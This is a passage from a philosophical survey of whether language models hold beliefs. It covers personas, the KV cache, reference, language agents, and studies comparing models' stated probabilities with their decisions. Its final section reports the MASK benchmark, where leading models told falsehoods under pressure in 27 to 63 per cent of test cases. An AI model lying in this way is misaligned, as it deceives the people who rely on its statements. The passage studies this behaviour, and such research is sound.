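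A conversation may also pass from one model to another, for instance when the software sends a harder question to a slower model. Chalmers thinks Ada would still be talking to the same thing, so in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* he ties the quasi-believer to a "thread", a series of instances each of which takes over the conversation from the one before. Congdon objects that software could switch between two models at every token and the text would probably still make sense, so threads exist, if at all, only at the scale of single tokens. That conclusion seems too strong. Two novelists who write alternate sentences can also produce a coherent story, which shows only that coherent text can have more than one author.

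Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates based on personas, stable characters that a model can adopt, such as the helpful assistant that its developers trained it to be. Chalmers receives many emails from people who think they have discovered a conscious being in their conversations with a model, and he calls this character Aura. In 2026 experiments that Beckmann and Butlin describe, Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 characters and averaged each model's activations for each character. The activations differed most between characters like teachers and librarians, at the assistant end, and characters like ghosts and demons, at the other. In a conversation where a model was repeatedly asked about its own experience, its activations moved steadily away from the assistant end as it began to talk like Aura. When the researchers stopped the activations from moving too far, the model no longer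 talked that way.

We could therefore say that a mind lasts only as long as one persona is active in a conversation, or that every appearance of the persona Aura, in any conversation with the same model, belongs to one mind. The second proposal requires personas to have natural boundaries, so that we can tell when Aura has returned, and Beckmann and Butlin regard the evidence for such boundaries as partial. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) doubts that the everyday notion of an AI includes anything like regions of activations. This doubt matters more to the question of what users think they are talking to than to the question of what explains the replies.

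The candidates have different implications for the belief that Ada's bridge is closed:

| Candidate believer | What happens to the belief |
|---|---|
| The weights | They never acquire it, because the conversation doesn't change them |
| A machine | It has the belief only while it is handling Ada's conversation |
| An instance | It keeps the belief until another model takes over |
| A thread | It can keep the belief through a change of model |
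| A persona in one conversation | The belief ends with the persona, but the next persona starts with one just like it |
| A persona across conversations | It may also believe, from another conversation, that the bridge is open |

The last two rows show why it is awkward to attribute this belief to a persona. If the model switched from the assistant to Aura halfway through the conversation, it could still tell Ada to avoid the bridge, because her message would still be in the text. Beckmann and Butlin concede that having to say a new mind has begun with someone else's memories is a real drawback. They compare the switch to the change in Phineas Gage, a railroad worker who became impulsive and rude after an iron rod went through his brain. We usually think that one man lived through the accident, even though people said he was no longer Gage.

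If Aura is instead one mind across all conversations, it can believe in one conversation that the bridge is closed and in another that it is open. Beckmann and Butlin think this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, since each branch of Aura's life has had different experiences. But to predict what Aura will tell Ada, we need to know what is in Ada's conversation. Pierre could compare his two beliefs about London if somebody told him that they were about the same city, but Aura could not compare its two beliefs about the bridge unless someone copied text between the conversations. Lasting values and traits may be best attributed to personas, while beliefs that come from a conversation fit instances or threads better.

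### Is the conversation part of the state?

An instance's state depends on more than the words on the screen. As a network processes each token, it stores numbers for use in processing later ones. At many points in the network, it stores a key, which marks what kind of information is available there, and a value, which holds the information. Engineers call these stored keys and values the KV cache. To process a later token, the network compares another list of numbers, the query, with the earlier keys and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best.

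The cache is much bigger than the text. Beckmann and Butlin give figures for Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, which has 80 layers with 8 sets of keys and values in each, and 128 numbers in each key or value. For every token it stores

80 × 8 × 2 × 128 = 163,840 numbers.

A text of 100 tokens therefore produces about 16 million numbers. A service that has to continue the conversation on another machine usually recomputes these numbers there instead of sending them. It runs the same weights over the text again and gets the same numbers, apart from small rounding differences. So the only lasting change a conversation needs to leave between replies is a longer text.

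Jonathan Birch argued in 2025 that this is too little to connect one step of a conversation with the next. He thinks the character a user seems to be talking to is an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, defend the view that such characters could have minds and persist. Beckmann and Butlin reply to Birch that the cache connects the steps far more richly than the text does, and give a rhyme as an example. Asked for a line to follow "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, found activity representing "rabbit" inside the model before it had written the first word of its line. If the software had switched to another model after "His hunger", the new model might have ended the line with a different rhyme,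 such as "habit".

The example shows that the text alone doesn't determine the state, since "rabbit" wasn't yet in it. But the same model would arrive at "rabbit" again if it reprocessed the text, so the example doesn't show that the cache holds anything beyond what the text and the weights together determine. Birch can accept all this. The disagreement is about whether a mind could last through a conversation if its earlier states have to be rebuilt from a record of what it said. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that we could describe this either as one instance with interruptions or as a series of instances, each repeating the history of the last.

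Perhaps the transcript is only evidence about the state, as a diary is evidence of what its author thought. An experiment by Beckmann and Butlin gives this some support. They ran a model, Qwen 3 32B, on a conversation in which it had become Aura. Then they altered some of the stored numbers for its own earlier replies without changing the text. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unaltered version always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the altered version always called itself a language model. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the stored numbers. Beckmann and Butlin describe the result as preliminary, and it concerns one model and one kind of conversation.

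But tearing a page out of a woman's diary doesn't change what she believes, whereas if we delete Ada's message about the bridge and rebuild the cache, the model will no longer take the closure into account. In this respect the transcript is more like the notebook in an example that Andy Clark and David Chalmers published in 1998. A man with a failing memory writes down what he needs to know and looks it up when he needs it, and they argued that the notebook can hold his beliefs as other people's brains hold theirs.

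Even so, the instance need not believe every sentence in the transcript. If Ada wrote that the bridge is open and the model corrected her, both sentences would be in the text, much as the words of Gibbon's history could be on the screen in Stich's head without being among his beliefs. What the text contributes to the instance's beliefs depends on how the weights process it.

Brown's definition can allow for this without settling whether the text is literally part of a mind. If w is the weights and t is the text so far, we can take the pair (w, t) to specify the intrinsic state, and write what the instance believes in situation s, if it believes anything, as f((w, t), s). A typing error in t might make no difference to this in any situation, just as Ben's freckle made none to his belief state. If we took the weights alone to be the believer, Ada's message would move into s, and would be something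 in the model's surroundings, like the lake that Ana looked at. But then instances that recommend different routes would all share one belief state, which couldn't explain why one of them avoids the bridge. (The text t has to include everything the network processes. If a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, the state can change while it does so, as Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found when they split single runs into separate branches.)

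The conversation may then sit untouched for a week. If the service has discarded the cache, no activations exist, and only the text and the weights remain, possibly stored in different places. A dispositionalist can say that the instance keeps its belief, as a sleeping person does, because it would still give the same directions if Ada wrote again. Someone who thinks a belief is a stored representation has to say whether Ada's English sentence is that representation, even though the network can't use the sentence until it has turned it into activations.

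### What ties the words to things

Stich imagined an atom-for-atom replica of himself, but a company can actually produce replicas of a model instance. Suppose Ada in Oslo and Bea in Texas each open a new conversation with the same model and type "It's sunny here. Do I need a coat?" The weights and the text are the same in both conversations. If the instances believe anything about the weather, one has a belief about Oslo and the other about Texas. Brown's acquaintance clause could explain the difference if receiving someone's message is a way of being acquainted with them. Each instance would then believe that it is sunny where the writer of its message is, and the two messages have different writers.

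The clause doesn't obviously help with words like "bear" or "Napoleon", which the model encountered only in its training text. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean. They imagined two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts one islander off and answers in his place. It does well with small talk. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it can't give her any useful advice.

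Later language models can give sensible advice about bears and sticks, because people have written a great deal about both. The story was therefore a poor guide to what a system trained on text can say, but Bender and Koller's claim about meaning doesn't depend on that prediction. They understood meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, and a system could give perfect advice about bears without any such relation to them.

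Shanahan (2024), in *Talking about large language models*, similarly argued that these systems are fundamentally unlike us. When we ask who first walked on the Moon, a basic language model computes which words are likely to come next, given the text that people have written. An encyclopedia also contains the answer without knowing anything. He thought that a system can have a belief about the world only if it can revise that belief in light of evidence from the world, which a bare text predictor cannot collect. Shanahan (2025) wrote that as the systems improve, even users who understand how they work find it harder to resist the feeling of interacting with another mind. This describes people's reactions and isn't evidence that the feeling is correct.

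It is also unclear how much the fact that a model computes likely words tells us about whether it has beliefs. A model might predict text about bridges well because it has a state that keeps track of which bridges are closed. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines several arguments that try to explain away a model's apparent mental states, including by pointing to how its behaviour came about. Chalmers (2024) argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that a being with no senses could in principle think, though what it could think about would be limited. This removes the objection that language models can't think because they have no senses, but it doesn't establish that they do think.

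Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen offered a more direct answer to Bender and Koller in 2024. People often refer to things they have never encountered. Cy knows Gilmore Lake only from his guidebook, but he still has a belief about it, because his use of the name goes back through the guidebook to people who had been there. Someone who thinks Napoleon was Spanish has a false belief, but it is still about Napoleon. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that a model's training text has a similar history, since people who had seen bears, or had heard about them from others, wrote the word "bear" in it. So the model's use of "bear" may refer to bears in the same way that Cy's use of "Gilmore Lake" refers to the lake.

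Bender and Koller's octopus would then also refer to bears, if the islanders had ever mentioned them. On this account, reference requires very little knowledge, and a speaker can refer to something even if nearly everything they believe about it is false.

Critics of this answer think it leaves out that Cy uses the name to mean whatever the guidebook's author meant by it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if their user has certain intentions, that language models don't have them, and that deferring to a community can't take their place. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, also denies that a chatbot's output has literal meaning, but thinks users make believe that it does, as people do with a character in a novel. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* accepts that a model's names aren't connected to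 the chains of human speakers, but argues that they can still refer because of what the model's designers intended.

If intentions are necessary for reference, we can't use the fact that a model's words refer to show that it has a mind, since it would already need some mental states for its words to refer. If they aren't necessary, the words can refer without any mind being involved, as the printed guidebook's words refer to Gilmore Lake. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the idea that even new sentences from a language model could inherit their meaning from human text, so that the model passes on information as a photocopier does.

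They then raise a difficulty for this idea. Sometimes a model makes up a new name for a new thing. For example, it might write a short program for Ada, call it "bridgecheck", and later tell her that bridgecheck has a bug. No human had used that name for that program, so the name can't have inherited its reference from anyone. If the model had beliefs and intentions, they would explain how the name came to refer, just as Ada's would if she had chosen it. Lederman and Mahowald note that interpretationists can accept this solution without supposing that the model is conscious or even intelligent. Someone who rejects it could say that Ada gives the name its reference when she starts using it, but this works less well for names that no user reads.

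### One model in two communities

If a model's words do get their reference from a community, we can put a model in Art's place. Most large models have processed plenty of medical text and wouldn't make his mistake. So imagine a small one, trained only on letters in which people complain about their arthritis and never explain what it is. A user describes a pain, and the model writes "You have arthritis in your thigh." In another possible community, people wrote exactly the same letters, but doctors use "arthritis" for rheumatoid ailments in general. A model trained on those letters in the same way ends up with the same weights, and it writes the same sentence in reply to the same message.

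The sentence is false in our community but may be true in the other. If the model believes what it wrote, it believes different things in the two communities, although (w, t) is the same in both. Burge found the same result for Art. The model's case is in some ways cleaner because its whole contact with the word consists of text that we could copy, so we don't have to suppose that two people could live matching lives.

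Unlike Art, who learned English from the same people he talks to, a model may learn words from one group and use them with another. In a British meeting, to table a motion is to bring it up for discussion, whereas in an American meeting it is to put it aside. A model trained on both kinds of English could write "They will probably table the motion" to one user in London and another in Washington, in reply to identical messages that don't reveal either user's location. Brown's competent-use clause depends on what the sentence expresses in the believer's linguistic community. If that community is the people who wrote the training text, nothing determines which meaning is right. If it is the people the model is talking to, two identical instances of the model believe nearly opposite things.

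A human in this position usually has one of the meanings in mind, and we could find out which by asking what she expects to happen to the motion next. We can ask the model the same question. If it describes the debate, it seems to have been using the word in the British way, even though the user is in Washington. The word's meaning would then depend on the instance's own state as well as on a community, and deference would explain less than it seemed to.

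### Believing that a sentence is true

Even if we knew which community to look at, we would learn only what the sentence expresses. Under Brown's clause, the model would still have to be competent to use the sentence and believe it is true.

Competence here means being able to use the sentence to assert what it expresses. A model clearly meets part of this condition, since it puts words like "arthritis" in the right places and draws suitable conclusions from sentences that contain them. It is less clear whether a model can assert anything. If asserting something means presenting it as what one believes, we would have to know whether the model has beliefs before we could tell whether it meets the whole condition.

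It is even harder to say what would count as a model believing that a sentence is true. Writing the sentence isn't enough, because a model asked for a story may write "Dragons guarded the bridge." Giving the sentence a high probability isn't enough either, because the probability is an estimate of how likely the words are to appear in that place, and people often write false sentences. For example, after "It is a myth that humans use only ten per cent of their", a model can give "brain" a high probability without taking the myth to be true.

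Brown's clause can turn a belief that a sentence is true into a belief about the sentence's subject, but it can't also explain every belief that a sentence is true. Let R be "The bridge is closed." To believe that the bridge is closed by way of R, the instance must already believe that R is true. If it can believe this only by way of a longer sentence, "The sentence 'The bridge is closed' is true," then it must already believe that the longer sentence is true. If that belief requires a still longer sentence, and so on, we never reach a belief that the clause can start from, so at least one belief must come from elsewhere.

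This isn't a problem for Brown's account of Art, because Art doesn't get all his beliefs through words. For a system that has received only text, the missing belief would have to be about the text itself. Such a system is best placed to have beliefs about sentences, because they reach it directly. It can detect R's length or language from R alone, but not that R is true, because that depends on the bridge.

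Brown's own idea of direct belief may offer an alternative. An instance directly believes that R is true if its state suits it to situations in which R is true and not to those in which R is false. An instance that plans routes around the bridge, rejects sentences that conflict with R, and expects heavier traffic elsewhere is suited in this way. But we can call it suited only if we assume that it is trying to get Ada to work, or at least that something counts as success for it. So asking what a model believes soon leads to asking whether we should explain anything it does by its goals.

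### Three answers, and the case of agents

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in 2025 that language models have beliefs and desires. They start from the fact that the models answer questions and make suggestions, and infer that the models have the beliefs and desires that these activities involve. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, describes this method as direct. It has the advantage of needing no particular theory of belief. But Block's machine also printed sensible replies to questions. A defender of the argument could deny that the machine answers anything. "Answering" would then mean more than producing the right words, and a sceptic could ask how we know that a language model does it.

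Goldstein and Levinstein instead start from theories of mental representation and examine five conditions that philosophers have proposed for it. The conditions are that an inner state carries information about the world, helps cause behaviour, takes part in reasoning of a familiar kind, shares the structure of what it represents, and results from something like natural selection. They conclude that language models satisfy all five. On their account, the representations are activations rather than output sentences, so a model could represent the bridge as closed whatever it writes.

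Activations are temporary, so the difficulty about lasting beliefs raised for Network A applies here too. Goldstein and Levinstein could say that an instance keeps a belief between replies because the weights and the text would produce the right activations again. The belief would then be a disposition to form representations, like the implicit beliefs that most defenders of inner sentences accept.

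Representing something isn't enough for believing it, and they are more cautious about whether language models have beliefs. Belief should also dispose a system to act, so they ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as attempts to reach a goal. They find the behaviour of language models in games suggestive but not decisive.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a stronger claim about language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with a memory and a way of carrying out plans. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville, which Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 with a version of GPT-3.5. Each agent in the town records its observations in a file as English sentences. It uses the language model to judge which memories are important, draw general conclusions from them, and plan its day. One agent started with the goal of holding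 a Valentine's Day party. It went round the town inviting everyone, asked what they would like to do, and worked their suggestions into its plans.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that such an agent believes that P when its memory file contains a sentence that means that P. We had to ask whether the text was part of the state in Ada's instance, but the Smallville program is designed so that the file is part of the agent's state. This arrangement comes close to Stich's picture of a screen in the head and a device that scans it. Narrow dispositionalists and interpretationists can agree, based on how the agent behaves, that it has beliefs, and the memory file is an obvious place for a representationalist to look for the representations.

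The proposal seems to give too much weight to individual sentences. The agent can't use its whole file at once, so a memory that the model never again selects as relevant may have no effect. The file also lacks the general knowledge that the agent relies on, such as that a party needs guests, which comes from the weights. A plausible account of what the agent believes would have to account for both facts, and wouldn't match the list of sentences in its memory.

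A supporter of Schwitzgebel's theory can also object that a language agent may feel nothing. Someone who believes that the party is tomorrow is disposed to feel surprise if nobody comes. Without such phenomenal dispositions, the agent would be at best a borderline believer, like the unconscious alien. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that most theories of belief don't require consciousness. They argue that desire doesn't require it either, by imagining someone who acts purely out of duty and takes no pleasure in it. This argument matters for belief too, because Stalnaker defines belief and desire together. If desire required pleasure and the agent couldn't feel any, it would have no desires for its beliefs to help satisfy, and the objection would apply even to a theory that defines belief without reference to feelings.

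Schwitzgebel's stereotypes also include a good deal of bodily behaviour, which text-only systems once seemed to lack entirely. But current systems write commands that make other programs run code, send messages and make bookings. If Ada's company lets a model direct its delivery vans, the model's belief that the bridge is closed, if it has one, can show in which streets the vans take. We can then compare what the model writes to Ada with where it sends the vans, rather than comparing two things it writes, as we had to do with a system that only talks.

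Tools also give the system some of what Shanahan thought was missing. The model can look up the bridge's status and receive a reply that depends on the bridge rather than on what people wrote years ago. If the reply is that the bridge has reopened, the model may send the next van across, or it may keep repeating what Ada told it. The reply still arrives as text, and the model has to treat it as a report about a bridge. But a mistake would now have consequences beyond the conversation, and some of them could come back to the model as evidence.

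## What language models' answers and decisions show

If a language model writes that a bridge is closed and then routes vans across it, no single belief about the bridge fits both the statement and the routing. Researchers usually look for such mismatches using degrees of belief, which allow more precise predictions than plain belief. For example, a dispatcher who thinks it 30 per cent likely that the bridge is closed should accept a short detour but not a very long one.

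Some philosophers doubt that a language model has degrees of belief to test. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that even if models have beliefs, it is unclear how to understand the strength of those beliefs. We can ask a model for a probability, but its reply is also text. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that the probabilities models gave at the time often broke the rules of probability, in ways that resembled human mistakes. This test compares a model's probabilities only with each other. We usually judge people's degrees of belief by their bets, so researchers have also compared the probabilities models state with the decisions they make.

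### One hidden number per case

The largest comparison is by Smolin and Wilder. They ask whether a single hidden number for each case, which they read as the model's degree of belief, predicts how the model will respond to many different prompts about that case. Each case turns on a yes-or-no question in one of three areas:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given a short medical profile
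- whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, given a transcript of the game so far
- whether people in one condition of a social-science experiment will score higher on average than people in the other, given the study materials

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each area, with 16 prompts per case. Three of the prompts ask how likely the answer is to be yes, with the reply given as a number, a point on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or one of several ranges. The other thirteen ask for a decision. One of these simply asks what to do, for instance whether to screen the patient for kidney disease.

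The remaining twelve present four decisions in three wordings each. In one decision, the model is told to screen a patient if the probability of disease is at least one third, told that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one, or offered a bet that wins 2 points if the patient is sick and loses 1 point otherwise. All three wordings should lead to the same choice. If p is the probability of disease, the bet is worth 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, which is positive when p is above 1/3. The other three decisions use thresholds of 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

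For each case, Smolin and Wilder then look for one number z, between 0 and 1, that accounts for all 16 answers. They restrict how z may affect the answers, because almost any behaviour would fit some hidden number if the connection could take any form. Wilder writes in *do llms have beliefs* that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, and that we can make any behaviour look rational by attributing bizarre enough beliefs and preferences. Smolin and Wilder therefore require that a higher z always make acting more likely, and that z be on the same scale as the language model's stated probabilities.

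They used about two thirds of the cases to estimate how each answer depends on z, and kept a fifth for testing. For each test case, they worked out z from the three probability answers alone and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also predicted the probability answers from the decisions in the same way. They scored the predictions mainly by concordance, which is the share of pairs ranked correctly among pairs of cases where the model's answers differed. For example, if a model recommended screening one patient and not another, the prediction ranks them correctly if it gave the first patient a higher chance of being screened. Guessing would score 0.5.

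The more capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and z accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Weak models scored much lower. For the best models, the probability they stated when asked had over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive performance of all their other answers combined. Asking a model how likely something is therefore seems to be a good way to find out z if the model is strong, but a poorer way if it is weak.

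### How sharply a model decides

Smolin and Wilder also tried to predict decisions in a wording, or an area, that they had left out when estimating how answers depend on z. For this they used the formula

logit Pr(act) = a + b(logit z − logit t),

where t is the threshold the prompt implies and logit p is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). The constant a is a general leaning towards or against acting, and b measures how sharply the model's choices respond to z.

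Suppose z is 0.6 and the threshold t is 1/3, as in the bet above. The odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for z and (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5 for t, so the difference between the logits is ln 1.5 − ln 0.5 = ln 3, or about 1.1. If a = 0 and b = 1, the odds of acting are 3 to 1, so the model acts with probability 0.75. If b = 4, the odds are 3⁴ = 81 to 1, and the probability is 81/82, or about 0.99. A model with a high b behaves almost as though it had a fixed cut-off, while one with a low b often acts against its estimate. If a were −1.1 and b were 1, the model would be about as likely to decline the bet as to accept it, although z is well above the threshold.

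With this formula, predictions for the most capable models stayed accurate even when both the wording and the area were new. Predictions for weaker models got much worse, partly because those models respond to the wording itself. They often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make an equivalent choice that was described differently. Smolin and Wilder don't call this irrational, since someone who dislikes risk might do the same. In the strongest models, the effect of wording largely disappears, and the cut-offs are close to those in the instructions.

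A weak model can therefore have something like a degree of belief that affects all its decisions, even if it doesn't use that degree as a probability. For example, its choices may vary with z even though it acts at 50 per cent when told to act at 20 per cent.

### Sixteen instances and one patient

Suppose sixteen doctors who have never met each answer a different one of the sixteen questions about every patient. Their answers would also be correlated, because a 70-year-old with diabetes and high blood pressure is more likely to have kidney disease than a healthy 25-year-old, whoever is judging. One number per patient, describing how ill the patient seems, would predict much of what the doctors said, even though the doctors shared no belief state.

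The sixteen answers from one model are more like unconnected judgments than they may appear. Each comes from a separate instance. In the kidney prompts, the question comes before the patient's details, so the instances have already processed different text when they reach the first fact about the patient. The sixteen are never all in the same state, and they share only the weights and the facts of the case. Smolin and Wilder found that two hidden numbers per case predicted the answers no better than one, but sixteen unconnected judgments may also share only a single estimate of risk.

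Some of the results suggest that the facts about the patient don't fully explain why a model's answers agree. Weak models were given the same facts, but their answers fit together much less well. The strongest models also changed their cut-offs by roughly the right amount when the instructions changed, which takes more than telling sicker patients from healthier ones. A good further check would be to predict one model's decisions from another model's probabilities. If these predicted the decisions as well as the model's own probabilities do, z would mainly reflect the patient. Cases that a model misjudges in a way other models don't would be especially useful, because the facts alone don't explain why its answers about them agree.

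Interpretationists hold that belief is nothing more than a good enough rational pattern in behaviour, so they can accept the results without this check. Representationalists will want to know whether the instances rely on a common estimate and, if so, where it is. In many cases the estimate may be in the text. All sixteen prompts include an instruction to give reasoning before the answer, so an instance could write that the patient has a 12 per cent chance of kidney disease and then compare this with a threshold of 10 per cent. The estimate would then guide the decision, as a belief should, but as a sentence the instance had already written.

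### Beliefs that branch

Smolin and Wilder directly tested the effect of reasoning in Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases in an area, they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning without asking for a number. They then continued each piece five times with a request for a probability, which gave 750 answers per model in each area.

About half the variation in the answers to a given case typically came from differences between the pieces of reasoning they followed. For example, suppose two answers following one piece of reasoning are 0.2 and 0.4, and two following another are 0.4 and 0.6. The four answers have a variance of 0.02. The averages for the two pieces of reasoning, 0.3 and 0.5, have a variance of 0.01, which is half the total.

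In a second version, they wrote 20 pieces of reasoning per case and followed each with all 16 prompts. An instance's answers were easier to predict, sometimes much easier, from other answers that followed the same reasoning. Answers that followed different reasoning about the same case still helped predict them. This fits the idea that instances of one model start with similar beliefs, which can diverge as the instances think.

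However, the instances that agree more closely also share more text. Someone who read in one piece of reasoning from the Werewolf game that Jamie has dodged every question, and in another that Jamie's defence sounds honest, could guess which would lead to the higher number. The experiment shows that what a model has written affects its later judgments and decisions, but it gives little reason to think that the model has a belief apart from that text.

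Finding such a belief would require a question that the visible text leaves open. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a version of twenty questions in which the model has to secretly choose an item from a list, keep to it, and answer yes or no while the user tries to guess it. Suppose it has said that the item is alive and is not an animal. An oak and a rose both fit. A model could keep giving consistent answers without having chosen either. To check for a choice, we could stop the game there and ask for the item many times, each time from the same transcript. If the model answered "oak" half the time and "rose" the other half, it would be hard to argue that it had chosen one. If it always answered "oak", its weights would have to be determining the choice, because the transcript alone doesn't.

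### Diagnoses that carry extra information

An earlier study that Wilder also worked on, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), compares models' stated probabilities with both their decisions and the true outcomes. The researchers reason that if a stated probability sums up everything a model has concluded about a patient, also knowing the model's decision should not help us predict whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives many patients the same 30 per cent chance of heart disease but diagnoses only some of them. If those it diagnoses are ill more often than the rest, its decisions reflect something that its stated probabilities left out.

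Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnosis tasks, and all 16 combinations of model and task failed the test. To measure how badly, they checked how much better they could predict the true diagnosis from the model's decision and stated probability together than from the probability alone. On average, adding the decision reduced the prediction error by about 5 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and by about 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout.

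A model could fail the test without any instance holding back what it believes. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. If each instance reaches its own slightly different estimate, as the branching experiment suggests, then the probability and the decision are a bit like two doctors' opinions, which usually predict better together than either does alone. Rounding could also produce a small failure, since a model that answers "30 per cent" for both 28 and 32 has left out information that might affect its decision.

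Yamin and colleagues also tested whether decisions move in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. They looked for any preferences that could explain the pattern, without assuming how the model weighs different mistakes. In 9 of the 16 combinations, the decisions clearly moved the right way. In 6 the evidence was compatible with no movement over part of the range, and in 1, Llama 4 Scout's diagnoses of children with fever, they moved the wrong way at some point.

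These results mostly agree with Smolin and Wilder's. In both studies, the numbers that strong models state are good but imperfect guides to their decisions. Smolin and Wilder also repeated the check for leftover information, using z in place of a single stated number, and found little left over for capable models.

### Betting against one's own estimate

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*. They asked seven models for probabilities on 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They then had the models bet at the odds implied by the site's forecasts, which gave "yes" a 45.4 per cent chance on this question. A model that had given a probability of 60 per cent should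 bet on "yes".

No model bet on the side its own estimate favoured more than 79 per cent of the time in any setting, and the GPT models often bet against their estimates more than half the time. Most of the models could follow the rules of betting. When the event was a fair coin toss and the odds were clearly wrong, GPT-4o and the two Gemini 2.5 models made exactly the right bets. The models also tended to choose the same side of a question when Pal and colleagues told them to value winnings differently. Their bets were therefore fairly consistent with one another, but not with their stated probabilities.

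Part of the disagreement with Smolin and Wilder may be due to the models, since the two studies have none in common and Pal and colleagues tested older ones, including GPT-4o and small versions of Llama and Gemma. The bets also differ, because the odds in the kidney study give no information about the patient, whereas a Metaculus forecast is evidence about the event. A model that gave the forecast a lot of weight would have little reason to bet either way, and slight changes in its estimate could make it bet on the wrong side. That could explain many mismatches, but it doesn't easily explain a model that bets against its estimate most of the time, since random errors should still leave its bets matching its estimate about half the time.

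Smolin and Wilder's method is also more lenient, because it learns how each model's decisions relate to its stated estimates before predicting what it will do. Suppose a model accepts an even bet only when it has said that winning is at least 80 per cent likely. At 70 per cent it turns down a bet that its own estimate favours, which counts as a failure if we compare the estimate directly with the decision. But once we know its cut-off, we can predict its decisions perfectly. Whether such a model acts on its beliefs depends on whether we allow it unusual preferences, as we normally do with people.

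### Changing one's mind by the right amount

Pal and colleagues also tested how models respond to evidence. They recorded a model's probability that a patient had diabetes, first given some of the patient's measurements and then given all of them. They also asked the model how likely the new measurements would be if the patient did, or did not, have diabetes. From these answers and the first probability, they used Bayes' theorem to calculate what the second probability should be. The models' second probabilities differed from the calculated ones by up to 30 per cent on average.

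For example, a model might initially give diabetes a probability of 0.2, which is odds of 1 to 4, and estimate that the new measurements are four times as likely in a diabetic as in a non-diabetic. The odds should then become 4 to 4, for a probability of 0.5. If the model gives 0.8, it is incoherent by 0.3. But if the measurements are really sixteen times as likely in a diabetic, the correct odds are 16 to 4, and the correct probability is 0.8. The model's incoherent answer would then be more accurate than the 0.5 that follows from its own estimates.

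*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a model to take evidence into account. Some gave nearly Bayesian results, while others seemed to follow a rule of thumb the model had learned. The rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation, which Chen and colleagues take to mean that the models' probabilities describe the world wrongly. In Pal and colleagues' diabetes test, by contrast, the calculated probability predicted the diagnosis better than the stated one for every model except GPT-4o. But there the models had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning, and Pal and colleagues took the probabilities from how likely each letter was.

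*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that models don't update accurately without reasoning, and that the probabilities a model gives in separate conversations often break basic rules of probability. Stronger models are mostly coherent within one conversation, but this coherence may be less impressive than it sounds, because a model that has already given "yes" 0.7 only has to subtract to give "no" 0.3. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* reports that larger and more capable models follow Bayes' theorem more closely, even when they have been trained only to predict text.

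None of this directly contradicts Smolin and Wilder, who held the evidence fixed and asked whether one estimate fits many decisions, whereas Bayes' theorem relates estimates made on different evidence. Yamin and colleagues found that models that did well on their decision tests didn't necessarily give coherent probabilities. People's beliefs are often incoherent too, like those of the woman in Brown's lottery example, but we don't conclude that people have no beliefs. Incoherence is a bigger problem for anyone trying to put an exact number on a model's degree of belief, because the number may depend on how they ask.

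### What a model has to believe in order to lie

Someone who says something false without realising it isn't lying, so a test for lying has to establish what the speaker believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, do this for language models. One of their test questions is whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent (it was 11.4 per cent). They give the model a prompt that pressures it to say something false, such as a request to write a statement for an organisation that would benefit from the falsehood. In separate conversations, they ask the question neutrally three times and, because it has a yes-or-no answer, add two indirect questions about the same fact.

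Another language model reads the replies and records the answer each one gives. If the neutral and indirect answers agree, MASK counts them as the model's belief, and a contrary statement under pressure as a lie. If they disagree, MASK records "no belief" and doesn't count any statement under pressure as a lie. In March 2025, ten leading models lied in between 27 and 63 per cent of the examples. When Ren and colleagues followed up GPT-4o's statements by removing the pressure and asking whether it had lied, its answer matched MASK's classification 84 per cent of the time.

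Repeating the question is a reasonable minimum check. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) finds that leading models rarely contradict themselves when asked the same thing several times. Models further trained on a narrow task often do, and may take incompatible positions on topics such as AI safety. Ren and colleagues also found that larger models passed their consistency checks more often. Smolin and Wilder's results offer some support for relying on a few direct questions, though their results concern uncertain cases and MASK's questions are mostly about established facts.

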